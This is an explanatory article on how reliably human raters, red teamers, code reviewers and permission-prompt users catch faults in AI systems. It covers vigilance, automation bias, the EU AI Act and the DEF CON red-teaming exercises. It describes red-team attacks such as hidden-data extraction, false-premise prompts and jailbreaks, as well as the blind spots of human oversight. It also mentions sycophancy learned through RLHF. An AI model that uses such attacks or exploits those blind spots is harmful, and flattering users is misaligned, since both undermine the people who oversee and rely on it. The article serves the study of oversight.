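# How well human testers and code reviewers catch problems in AI systems

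## Who checks AI systems, and what the work consists of

A human check on an AI system is a point at which a person looks at what the system has produced, or is about to do, and can object. Most of the systems discussed here are large language models, which are programs that a company trains on very large amounts of text until they can answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. Raters judge a model's answers during training. Employees, outside experts and volunteers then try to make it misbehave. Once it is in use, members of the public report faults and programmers read the code it writes. Some people run it as an agent, meaning a system that takes actions such as running commands or editing files, and they approve or refuse those actions one at a time.

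Only some of this work is paid, and the time available ranges from a moment to more than half a year. Code reviewers and the users who answer an agent's requests can usually stop something by themselves, while the others advise.

### Raters during training

A model that has only learned from text makes an awkward assistant, so companies train it further on judgements of its answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this procedure for ChatGPT. OpenAI first trains the model to imitate good answers written by people or other models. It then has the model answer prompts, scores the answers with reward signals (whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it), and trains the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. When the scores come from human preferences, the technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback,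 or RLHF.

Raters supply those preferences. A rater typically sees a prompt with two or more candidate answers and marks the better one, or scores a single answer, and submits nothing else. Most raters are paid contract workers, but ordinary users do similar work unpaid. For an update in April 2025, OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT in training. OpenAI's description gives no figures for raters' pay or the time they spend on an answer. Raters have no say over a release, but their errors can have a greater effect than those of other checkers. If raters prefer a pleasing wrong answer to a correct one, training makes the model more likely to repeat the error.

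### Testers before release

A tester is anyone who uses a model to find bad behaviour. Testing in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave is called red teaming. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, trace the term to the US military of the 1960s, which used it when modelling Soviet behaviour.

A company's own employees usually start the testing. They choose the first areas to test because they know what the company expects of the new model and have seen the first results. Some of them do this full time. For example, OpenAI advertised for a *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* to lead red teaming on biological and chemical risks and guide the outside testers.

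*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company works with outside testers. OpenAI chooses them to suit the model. For GPT-4 it prioritised the natural sciences, cybersecurity and power-seeking behaviour, and for the image generator DALL-E 3 it prioritised misinformation and bias. Members of its red teaming network are paid for their time and work under a non-disclosure agreement. Under the network's 2023 terms, they could contribute as little as five hours a year.

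The version of a system that experts test depends on when they are brought in. An early version may have no safeguards, which helps the company judge the underlying risk, but it is hard to use and differs from anything the public will get. A later version may refuse some requests but lack the filters around the finished product. Even the last version before release can lack the monitoring and enforcement that operate in public use. Only the released product has all of these protections, and users already have access to it by then.

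Some testers work in the ordinary chat window, others send prompts by program, and others use an interface that shows several answers side by side. Their instructions range from open exploration to a fixed list of risks. Each tester submits written findings, which typically include the prompt and the model's answer, the kind of harm, a rating of its seriousness and notes on how the tester arrived at the rating. OpenAI's staff then decide whether each example breaks an existing policy and, if no policy covers it, whether to write one. They also turn some prompts into automated tests for later models.

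Crowdworkers, whom companies recruit online and pay by the hour, get far less time. In the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, all from the early years of chatbots, crowdworkers and visitors to live events spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Two other exercises ran for six to seven months before release. Volunteers at public events usually did a single task. CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that participants at the 2024 DEF CON hacker convention had to show that an input was statistically likely to produce a bad answer, and that judges read every report by hand. Volunteering is less demanding in an opt-in preview, where interested users try a model early and send comments. OpenAI said in 2025 that it would add such previews for some releases.

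All six exercises found harmful or risky behaviour, but none led to a decision to withhold the model. Feffer and colleagues suggest that conflicts of interest may keep employees from ever recommending that a model be withheld, while outsiders, who might recommend it, often lack the power to carry it out. Those cases are old for this field. OpenAI already let some safety evaluations block a launch, and in May 2025 it promised that less measurable concerns about a model's behaviour could block one too. That gives testers' opinions more weight, but the company still decides whether to launch.

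### Reports after release

Testing continues after a model is released to the public. OpenAI may ask members of its network to examine a model already in use, and some companies run bounty programmes that pay outsiders for the faults they find. Anyone else can report a fault too, if only by clicking a thumbs-down. These people see the product as every user sees it and have no deadline. Their reports range from one click to a documented method of getting round a safeguard. Only the company can withdraw or repair the model, and users remain exposed to the fault until it does.

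### Code reviewers and the pull request

Models also write software, and someone has to decide whether to use it. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. Some of that code helps to build the next models. Bodkin and colleagues point out that an error that gets into a trained model is costly to fix, because the company has to retrain the model.

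The usual human check is code review, in which a person other than the author reads a change before the project accepts it. The change arrives as a pull request, a proposal that shows exactly which lines would differ. Take an invented online shop that charges €4.90 for delivery and wants to deliver orders of €50 or more free of charge. A programmer asks a coding agent to make the change. The agent works on a separate copy of the code, replaces one line and opens a pull request with a title, a sentence of explanation and this comparison:

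```
- delivery = 4.90
+ delivery = 0 if total > 50 else 4.90
```

The line with the plus sign replaces the line with the minus sign. Automated tests then try orders of €40 and €60, and the code gives the right result for both. Next, a colleague opens the pull request as code reviewer. She notices that a customer who spends exactly €50 still pays for delivery, because the new line requires more than 50, and she comments beside it to ask for a correction. The agent replaces `>` with `>=` and adds a test for €50. The reviewer reads and approves the new version, and the programmer merges it into the shop's software.

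She could also have clicked "approve" at the first reading without leaving a comment. An approval without comments looks the same in the project's records whether the reviewer spent twenty minutes on the change and found it sound or never read it.

Code reviewers in companies are employees who fit reviews in between other tasks. In open-source projects, whose code anyone may use and improve, many reviewers are volunteers. Reviewers rarely have a fixed time for a review. They see the changed lines, an explanation of the change and the test results, and they can open the rest of the code. Many projects block merging until a reviewer approves the change.

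### Users who answer permission prompts

A pull request shows the code an agent wrote but not the actions it took while writing it. A command can delete data, and reading a file can expose secrets, without leaving a trace in the finished code. For this reason, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, treats approving actions as a separate task from code review.

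Users check an agent's actions through permission prompts, which are requests to approve an action before the agent carries it out. Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, may read files without asking but needs approval to edit them or to run shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. The user can allow the action once or refuse it, and can often tell the program to stop asking. For edits, that instruction lasts until the session ends, but for a shell command it applies permanently within the project folder. Users can also attach a note to most answers, according to Anthropic's manual for the product.

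The person who answers a permission prompt is typically a programmer in the middle of other work who isn't paid separately for the task. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), developers face dozens or hundreds of these security decisions a day. The text on the screen may not help them much. For example, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) cites the command `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. A refusal does take effect immediately, so in that narrow sense the user has more power than an outside expert with months of access.

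Anthropic has begun to move the job of approving Claude Code's actions from users to an automated check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* identifies the problem as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve after many prompts. In August 2026, the company made the automated check the default on several subscription plans. Claude Code returns to manual prompts after the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

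### Human oversight in European law

The EU AI Act will require human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that selects job applicants. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, override their output and stop them. The design must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

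Article 14 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product laws in Annex I, such as those on medical devices. High-risk systems already on the market by then must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The article concerns oversight of systems in use, so it does not govern the work of raters or pre-release testers.

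### Catch rate, false alarm rate and coverage

Article 14 sets no minimum for how much an overseer must catch. Setting one would require distinguishing three measures. Suppose a hypothetical company receives 1,000 pull requests in a month, 50 of them contain a real fault, and its code reviewers have time to read 400.

| Pull requests | With a real fault | Harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Read and flagged | 12 | 19 | 31 |
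| Read and passed | 8 | 361 | 369 |
| Not read | 30 | 570 | 600 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The catch rate is the share of real problems a checker flags among those it reviews. The reviewers flagged 12 of the 20 faulty pull requests they saw, or 60%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that a checker wrongly flags, here 19 of 380, or 5%. Coverage is the share of all items that anyone has looked at, here 400 of 1,000, or 40%. A company could accurately advertise a 60% catch rate even though 38 of the 50 faulty pull requests went through.

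In practice, nobody can fill in the whole table. The company would see its 31 warnings but learn of a missed fault only when something broke, and perhaps not even then. Experimenters get around this by using planted faults, which are errors they insert themselves so that they know what a checker should find. An approval rate is hard to interpret without knowing what should have been rejected. Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them click by reflex. That may well be right, but if only one prompt in a thousand were dangerous, a user who made no mistakes would approve 99.9%.

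Coverage is harder to measure for a model than for code, because nobody can list everything that people might type into it. Time limits also reduce coverage. Feffer and colleagues found that crowdsourced testers kept to harms that were easy to produce, so more complex ones could remain untested.

### From the appearance of a problem to action

A checker with a high catch rate achieves nothing if no one acts on the warnings. Four steps must all succeed: a person sees the output or code containing the problem, notices the problem, and reports it, and then someone acts on the report. If each step succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, someone would act on only about 41% of problems (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

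The steps fail for different reasons. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a tester who tries it once may see nothing wrong. CSET noted that the DEF CON organisers wanted each prompt tested repeatedly for this reason. Testers need knowledge to notice a problem, and Ahmad and colleagues expect them to need more of it as models grow more capable. Testers also have to report something definite, which is hard when they have only a vague sense that a model's tone is wrong. The people who decide whether to act on a report may not have seen the problem themselves, and they have reasons to release on time.

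The number of people involved also differs by role. At a permission prompt, one person both notices the danger and refuses the action, without having to file a report. An outside expert's finding has to pass through the staff who sort the reports and then the managers who decide on the release. In April 2025, some of OpenAI's own testers said that a ChatGPT update seemed slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

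Most research methods cover only part of this sequence. In an experiment with planted faults, the problem is certain to appear and researchers can measure whether people notice and flag it, but no manager has to delay a release as a result. A project's review records show what reviewers wrote and what the team changed in response, but omit faults that everyone overlooked, unless those faults later caused trouble that someone traced back to them.

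## What probability and the psychology of attention predict

People can notice a failure only if it occurs in front of them. When a model fails only occasionally, whether they see a failure is partly luck, and a short calculation gives the odds. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied whether people notice a problem they are looking at. Most of their experiments used letters on a screen, X-ray images or simulated luggage, so the results are predictions about people who check AI systems, not measurements of them.

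### The odds of seeing a rare failure

Suppose that a model fails in a fraction p of conversations and that testers hold n conversations with it, each independent of the others. Any one conversation goes well with probability 1 − p, and all of them go well with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that testers see the failure at least once is what remains:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose a failure occurs in one conversation out of 100,000. Testers who hold 20,000 conversations have about an 18% chance of seeing it at least once, and they would need about 300,000 conversations for a 95% chance. If they recognise the failure only half the time it appears, the chance that they see and recognise it in 20,000 conversations falls to about 10%. If the company then releases the model and users hold 100 million conversations a day, the failure will happen about 1,000 times a day.

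The company has to estimate how high p could be from n test conversations that passed without a failure. The usual approach is to find the value of p at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance, by solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For large n the answer is very close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 20,000 clean conversations, the 95% upper bound is 3 in 20,000, or about one in 6,700. At 100 million conversations a day, that bound allows up to 15,000 failures daily. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the company can't tell from this test. If testers recognise only half of the failures they see, the bound doubles to 6/n.

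The calculation also depends on what counts as a trial. If testers run 50 prompts 400 times each, they have 20,000 conversations. But for a failure that depends on the wording of the prompt, n is closer to 50, and the upper bound is about 6% of prompts.

### Why attackers are not a random sample

The rule of three applies to test conversations that resemble a random sample of real use. Red teaming doesn't produce such a sample, because testers target the areas where they expect trouble. This makes them much more likely to find the kinds of failure they think of. For example, a trick for getting a poison recipe out of a model might appear in one of 10 million ordinary conversations. Twenty thousand ordinary test conversations would have a 0.2% chance of including it. A specialist who knows this kind of trick and succeeds on average once in 50 attempts would have an 87% chance of at least one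 success in 100 attempts.

Another failure may occur only when someone asks about a child's medicine late in a long conversation in Welsh. If the same specialist never tries that, each attempt has zero chance of finding the failure, and more attempts of the same kind don't help. If attackers find no failures in n attempts, that also doesn't show that the failure rate in ordinary use is below 3/n. To put a bound on that rate, a company needs a separate test with conversations sampled from real use, or from something close to it.

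People can also overlook things in plain view that they aren't expecting. *How did I miss that?* used a laboratory task to imitate how radiologists miss abnormalities they aren't specifically looking for. Observers searched for specific targets and for anything in certain broader categories at the same time. When the category targets were rarer, observers missed 37.5% of them but only 5% of the specific targets. When both kinds were equally common, observers missed 23% of the category targets and 9% of the specific ones, so rarity explains only part of the difference. A tester with a fixed list of risks is in a somewhat similar position, although reading a model's answers is very different from searching a picture.

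### What extra reviewers add

Companies can have more people review the same material. If three reviewers each catch 30% of faults and their misses are independent, all three miss a given fault with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so together they catch about 66%. If they all miss the same faults, the three together catch 30%, the same as one reviewer.

Real teams probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose each reviewer has a 60% chance of catching any given fault in one half of the faults, and no reviewer can recognise those in the other half. Each reviewer still catches 30% overall, but the team can never catch more than 50%.

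| How the misses relate | 1 reviewer | 3 reviewers | 10 reviewers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Independent | 30% | 66% | 97% |
| Half of the faults invisible to everyone | 30% | 47% | 50% |
| Identical | 30% | 30% | 30% |

In the 1990s, the programmer Eric Raymond popularized a saying about open-source software, "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". The saying holds in the first row of the table but not in the other two. The benefit of adding reviewers depends on how much they differ, so adding people with the same training and checklist may achieve little.

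Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024), in *Errors in visual search*, devised a way to tell whether people miss targets at random or consistently miss the same ones. They asked people to find a letter T among Ls and showed them the same displays twice, mixed in among others. Someone who misses 20% of targets on each showing should miss 4% both times if the misses are random (0.2 × 0.2), but 20% both times if they always miss the same targets. With clear white letters on grey, double misses were almost exactly as common as chance predicted. When the researchers used letters of varying brightness on a mottled background that roughly imitated a mammogram, double misses were more common than chance predicted, mostly because people kept missing the faint targets.

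A second look therefore helps most with faults that are easy to see but were overlooked by accident. But the experiment compared people with themselves, and a second person may notice faults that the first never would.

*Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (Spinellis, 2026) gives a reason to expect that reviewers will more often miss the same bugs in AI-written code. Human programmers err in many ways, through lapses, overconfidence or a misread specification, and a reviewer who thinks differently has a fair chance of spotting the mistake. A language model builds code out of likely continuations, so even its faulty code tends to look right. Spinellis argues this from psychology and doesn't measure it. *What Is Code Review For?*, an essay by a programmer, argues that catching bugs isn't the purpose of code review. Because people tire after about 400 lines and miss what they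 aren't looking for, it recommends leaving bugs to automated tests and having reviewers watch for recurring kinds of error and share knowledge within the team.

### Rare targets

Most of what a code reviewer or a user of an agent looks at is harmless, and the rarity of problems makes people more likely to miss each one. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) varied how often a target appeared in a simulated baggage-screening task. Observers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

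Players of an airport-screening game also missed rare items more often. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, they found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The game did not randomise which items were rare, so some of the rare ones may simply have been harder to recognise. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the same effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

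Such misses could come from a loss of sensitivity, meaning that observers become less able to tell a target from its surroundings, or from a shift in criterion, meaning that they see as well as before but demand more evidence before reporting a target. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications to separate the two. When targets were rare, the criterion moved towards answering "nothing there" by 1.80 standard deviations, a very large shift. Sensitivity changed by 0.13, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change.

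The size of the shift is less certain than its direction. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can happen when journals prefer striking results. Caruso and colleagues could also obtain usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons. The shift was larger in experiments that told observers after every trial whether they had been right. Code reviewers and testers seldom learn immediately what they missed, so the laboratory figures may overstate the effect on them. In some experiments without any feedback, people sorting items into categories did the opposite, widening a category as its members became rarer. Raters who judge whether answers are harmful might do the same.

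If the main problem is a shift in criterion, people who expect more targets should find more of them and also raise more false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried, and the results roughly fit this prediction. The only remedy that increased detection of rare targets was short bursts in which targets were common and observers got feedback, and it also increased false alarms.

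Having two people search together was one of the six remedies that failed. Rarity may have made both people reluctant to report a target, which would have made their misses overlap. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested inserted catch trials, which are similar to faults planted among real cases, and found that they raised sensitivity no more than having two people screen each image.

People may miss rare targets because their attention drifts, as well as because they are cautious about reporting them. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays and tracked when their attention drifted. They attribute most misses of rare targets to that drift. If they are right, warning reviewers that faults are more common than they seem won't help much once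 they have stopped concentrating on the code.

### Loss of vigilance over time

Attention also declines during a long task. In 1948, Mackworth ran the first major laboratory studies of this decline and found that people detect fewer brief signals the longer they keep watch, according to *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025). *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* reviews literature showing that the decline typically sets in within 20 to 35 minutes, with half of it in the first 15. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, a study of air traffic controllers, cites a 15% fall in detection over 30 minutes of monotonous work.

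Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call the decline one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology but say that researchers still disagree about its cause. Part of the dispute is over how much of the decline is a change in sensitivity and how much is a change in criterion. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* describes the view that much of it reflects a growing reluctance to report a signal, driven by motivation and effort, rather than a reduced ability to perceive one. The remedy depends on the cause, since shorter shifts are a natural response to fatigue but may do little for someone who has concluded that no signal will appear.

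These experiments fit some human checks better than others. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that vigilance tasks use fleeting signals, while in screening the image stays in view until the person moves on. Watching an agent's output scroll past is like a vigilance task. Code review is more like screening, because a pull request stays available until the reviewer is done with it. A permission prompt also waits for the person, yet an experiment in which people approved an agent's commands still found that their catch rate fell over a session.

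### Automation bias

Unlike Mackworth's watchkeepers, code reviewers and users of agents also check the output of a system that is usually right and often supplies its own explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how much a wrong suggestion can matter. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each to a category on a standard scale. Beside each image they saw a suggested category, which they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

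| Experience of the radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced participants were misled less often, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these images wrong. The experimenters chose which suggestions would be wrong, so the figures measure how people respond to advice, not how any real product performs.

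A wrong suggestion also reduces the benefit of adding reviewers. Three people who first read the same confident explanation are likely to make the same mistake, when they might have made different mistakes if each had formed their own opinion.

### Bainbridge on supervising automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers automate a process because they consider the human operator unreliable, but then leave the operator to do whatever they couldn't automate, watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. She saw this as a problem that more careful operators couldn't solve. Bainbridge was a psychologist writing about chemical plants, power stations and aircraft, and she supported her argument with examples rather than an experiment.

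Bainbridge cites Mackworth's work to argue that nobody can effectively watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Managers sometimes require a written log to hold the operator's attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Judging the computer's decisions is harder still. The plant uses a computer because it makes certain decisions faster and with more information than a person can, so the operator can't check in real time whether each one is correct and can only decide whether the outcome looks acceptable. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task" when the plant brought in the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough.

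Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An expert operator who has only monitored for a while may handle the controls like a beginner, just when something unusual has gone wrong. Taking over also requires a sense of what the process is doing, which takes time to build up. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get it. She suspected that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand. She added that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice.

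She recommended using alarms for monitoring, having operators spend part of each shift in manual control or practise on a simulator, and designing automatic systems to fail in obvious ways. She also warned against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it.

Much of this also applies to AI-written code. Bodkin and colleagues, who draw on Bainbridge, cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Using AI impaired their understanding of the library and their ability to read and debug code. Bodkin and colleagues also quote an OpenAI researcher who said he barely looks at raw code anymore.

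Unlike Bainbridge's operator, who had to keep pace with a running plant, a code reviewer can stop, run the program and ask for a smaller change. Checking a finished answer can also be much easier than producing it. The reviewer in the online shop noticed the missing case of exactly €50 without writing the code herself. A reviewer's advantage over the plant operator shrinks when changes arrive faster than anyone can read them.

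### Green's case against oversight rules

If people are this unreliable as supervisors, a law that requires supervision might do harm. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, makes that case in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He surveyed 41 policies on software that governments use for decisions about people, and found that people can't do what the policies expect of them, for much the same reasons that the experiments above suggest. As a result, he argues, treating a human overseer as a safeguard makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty or controversial software, and lets the agency and the vendor shift blame to the overseer when the software goes wrong.

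One of his examples is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider a commercial score that predicts reoffending. It did so partly because judges were free to disregard the score. If judges are poor at recognising a wrong score, that is a weak reason to allow it. Green would require an agency to justify using the software at all, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both for public review before adopting the software.

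Defenders of oversight can reply that how well people check depends on conditions that a rule can set. Green himself discusses cases in which staff overrode a system's errors, and designs that force people to think before they accept its advice. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports experiments in which a warning that the AI could be wrong made people less likely to adopt its bias. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

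Bodkin and colleagues build on this by proposing what they call comprehension audits. Independent auditors would select pieces of an AI company's research and question the people responsible, who would have to explain the work without help from an AI. If they couldn't, development of that piece would stop until they could. This form of human oversight would require demonstrated understanding for approval, not just a signature.

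That reply agrees with much of Green's argument, since on both views a bare requirement for a human overseer is worth little without evidence that the overseer can do the job. Article 14 of the EU AI Act only partly meets his demand, because it sets no minimum catch rate. The remaining dispute is over what would happen without the rule. Suppose that an agency's software would make 100 harmful errors a year and that an overseer would catch 30. If the agency would have adopted the software anyway, the overseer prevents 30 harms. If it could adopt the software only because the law accepts an overseer as a sufficient safeguard, the rule results in the 70 harms that the overseer misses.

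## What public testing exercises and bounties have found

In a public testing exercise, hundreds or thousands of people try to make working language models misbehave, and the organisers record the results. These records are more direct evidence about human testers than laboratory search tasks with letters or luggage. But nobody plants faults in such an exercise, so the records include only the problems that people found.

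### The DEF CON 31 challenge of 2023

The first very large exercise took place in August 2023 at the DEF CON 31 hacker convention in Las Vegas. AI Village, a machine learning security group at the convention, organised it with two nonprofits, Humane Intelligence and SeedAI, with White House support. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people tested language models from eight companies: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. The organisers reported more than 165,000 messages in their Business Wire press release, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, but their slides of initial data, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, give an exact count of 164,208, in 17,469 conversations. Both people's questions and models' replies count as messages.

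Contestants had 50 minutes and could choose from a list of 21 tasks, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. One task was to make a model reveal a hidden credit card number, and others were to make it get a sum wrong or claim to be human. Contestants submitted a conversation for grading when they thought they had succeeded, and earned points if the graders accepted it.

Contestants submitted 6,384 conversations and the graders accepted 2,702, or 42%. The slides list the rate as 45.39%, which doesn't match their own counts. The table combines the number of conversations on each task, from the slides, with the acceptance rates that ITPro Today took from the organisers' full report, published in 2024.

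| What the model had to do | Conversations | Submissions accepted |
|---|---:|---:|
| Make a mathematical error | 1,668 | 76% |
| Describe an invented place as real | 1,069 | 61% |
| Reveal a hidden credit card number | 2,350 | over 50% |
| Give the user administrator rights at a fictitious firm | 1,378 | over 50% |
| Invent or misstate a US law | 435 | 45% |
| Treat a minority and a majority group inconsistently | 191 | 40% |
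| Call one group of people less valuable than another | 773 | 24% |
| Excuse human rights violations | 529 | 20% |

These percentages are shares of the conversations that contestants chose to submit, not failure rates. Contestants never submitted about 11,000 of the 17,469 conversations, and accepted submissions make up only 15% of the total. Even that 15% doesn't measure how often the models would fail in ordinary use, because contestants were trying to make them fail. The models tested are also three years old.

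Contestants got the models to make false statements much more easily than to endorse abuse. One well-known trick for overriding a model's instructions failed in all 580 attempts, while questions that contained a false assumption often worked. For example, Qatar is not a significant iron producer, but when a contestant asked how its position as the world's biggest producer affected the world economy, the chatbot described the country's large reserves of iron ore.

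The contestants had found a kind of failure that matters in ordinary use, because people often ask questions with mistaken premises without meaning any harm. The report's summary, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), warns that innocent users may steer a model towards the answer they want to hear with such questions.

The credit card task drew 12 times as many conversations as the one on inconsistent treatment of groups. Only 414 conversations tested whether a model behaved worse in another language than in English, a task the organisers rated suitable for experts. Andreas Haupt, a doctoral student who finished in the top ten, told CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* that the models were more likely to state falsehoods confidently in German than in English. This is one person's observation, but it came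 from one of the less popular tasks.

Whether a submission was accepted also depended on who graded it. In AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, one of the organisers recounts that he couldn't grade some submissions at a July 2023 rehearsal at Howard University because he lacked the cultural background. He concluded that one person could do the first sorting but that several people were needed for final grades. At DEF CON, a contestant got a model to say that doctors have more value than people in other professions. Some graders thought this completed the task of getting the model to call one group less valuable, while others thought the model was only describing the profession's value to society.

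Nobody can use the published results to compare the companies, because the organisers had agreed to hide which company's model a contestant was using and released the data without company labels. Some companies supplied research models with little safety training and others products with extra filters, so each percentage averages over very different systems. Employees of Google and Cohere, two of the companies tested, co-wrote the report, which states that its authors did the analysis independently.

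### The 2024 event and the demand for systematic flaws

A single bad answer from a language model is weak evidence of a defect. AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* points out that if a model behaves properly 99% of the time, a tester can expect to find a failure in about 100 tries. For DEF CON in August 2024, the organisers therefore asked for statistical evidence of a systematic flaw.

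*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the event from the judges' side. The target was OLMo, an open language model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, together with WildGuard, a filter meant to block harmful requests and answers. The institute wrote a model card, a document stating what the system is for and how well it should perform, and deliberately made its claims too ambitious. Behaviour outside the stated purpose and scope counted as a flaw. Contestants had to show that a flaw contradicted the card and argue, with evidence, that it was important.

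Over two days, 495 people submitted 200 reports and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 available. The judges returned most reports at the first stage of review, usually because the contestant had produced a single example of a kind of failure the institute already knew about. Spot checks found several reports whose arguments didn't match their data. The judges could check this because the system logged every prompt and answer, including failed attempts.

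Contestants responded quickly to the payment rules. Many were new to this kind of argument, so on the first day the judges introduced a $50 prize for an interesting single example and raised the prize for a systematic flaw to $500. The judges then received so many single examples of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) that they stopped paying $50 for them the same evening. One security engineer was frustrated when the judges first rejected his single examples, and again when they stopped paying for jailbreaks. He then built systematic demonstrations and earned $2,350 in all, almost a third of the money paid.

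Contestants found jailbreaks that the institute's safety programme had not accounted for. While processing the reports, the judges also discovered that they had connected the filter to OLMo more permissively than they expected. When the filter detected a harmful request, the system sent the request to OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, which was less safe than a guaranteed refusal because OLMo could still comply.

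A policy researcher showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented, although the model card could be read as supporting that use. The institute had already ruled out legal advice in another document, which the contestants hadn't seen, and it then changed the model card to rule it out there too. McGregor and colleagues expect the new warning to make harm substantially less likely among responsible users, but they didn't measure this, and the warning doesn't stop the model from answering.

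### Exercises with governments in the United States and Singapore

Both DEF CON events drew on people already at a hacker convention. In September and October 2024, Humane Intelligence opened an online exercise to any adult resident of the United States and enrolled 457 people. The exercise was part of a pilot called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three scenarios, in which testers tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice about food, a travel adviser produce factual errors or senseless plans, and a film and television guide reveal spoilers.

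NIST's ARIA pilot compared three levels of testing on seven applications from five organisations, according to the NIST report by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues: scripted tests of the model, red teaming, and field testing by people using the application. Annotators labelled the conversations, and the testers answered questionnaires about them. According to *Branching Out* (2025), a single engineer typically ran the scripted tests, so only red teaming and field testing produced data on how people perceived the answers. NIST then combined the results into a "measurement tree", which builds an overall score from separate scores for each risk and each level of testing. An application that held up under scripted tests but failed with real users would have different scores at those two levels.

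Such a comparison could help show whether attackers find the problems that matter in ordinary use. But Kennedy and colleagues focus on how they designed the exercise. They don't report how many failures the 457 people found or which failures the developers already knew about. NIST has continued with the method and published a manual for planning such evaluations in September 2026.

The testers at an October 2024 exercise at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and security, came from the 30 best performers in the earlier online round. They worked in two teams on systems submitted by four companies or other owners, including a text-to-video generator. They looked for failures in six categories of risk from NIST's guidance on generative AI and also judged whether the categories were useful for testing.

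Testers found 139 ways to make AI systems misbehave, including by producing misinformation and leaking personal data, according to Briefly's *Inside the Biden Administration's Unpublished Report on AI Safety*, a summary of a *WIRED* article. They also found faults in the NIST guidance. The government never published the report, reportedly because officials feared a clash with the incoming Trump administration. Without the report, outsiders can't tell how serious the 139 problems were or how many were variants of the same weakness. Companies that hadn't taken part couldn't use the findings either.

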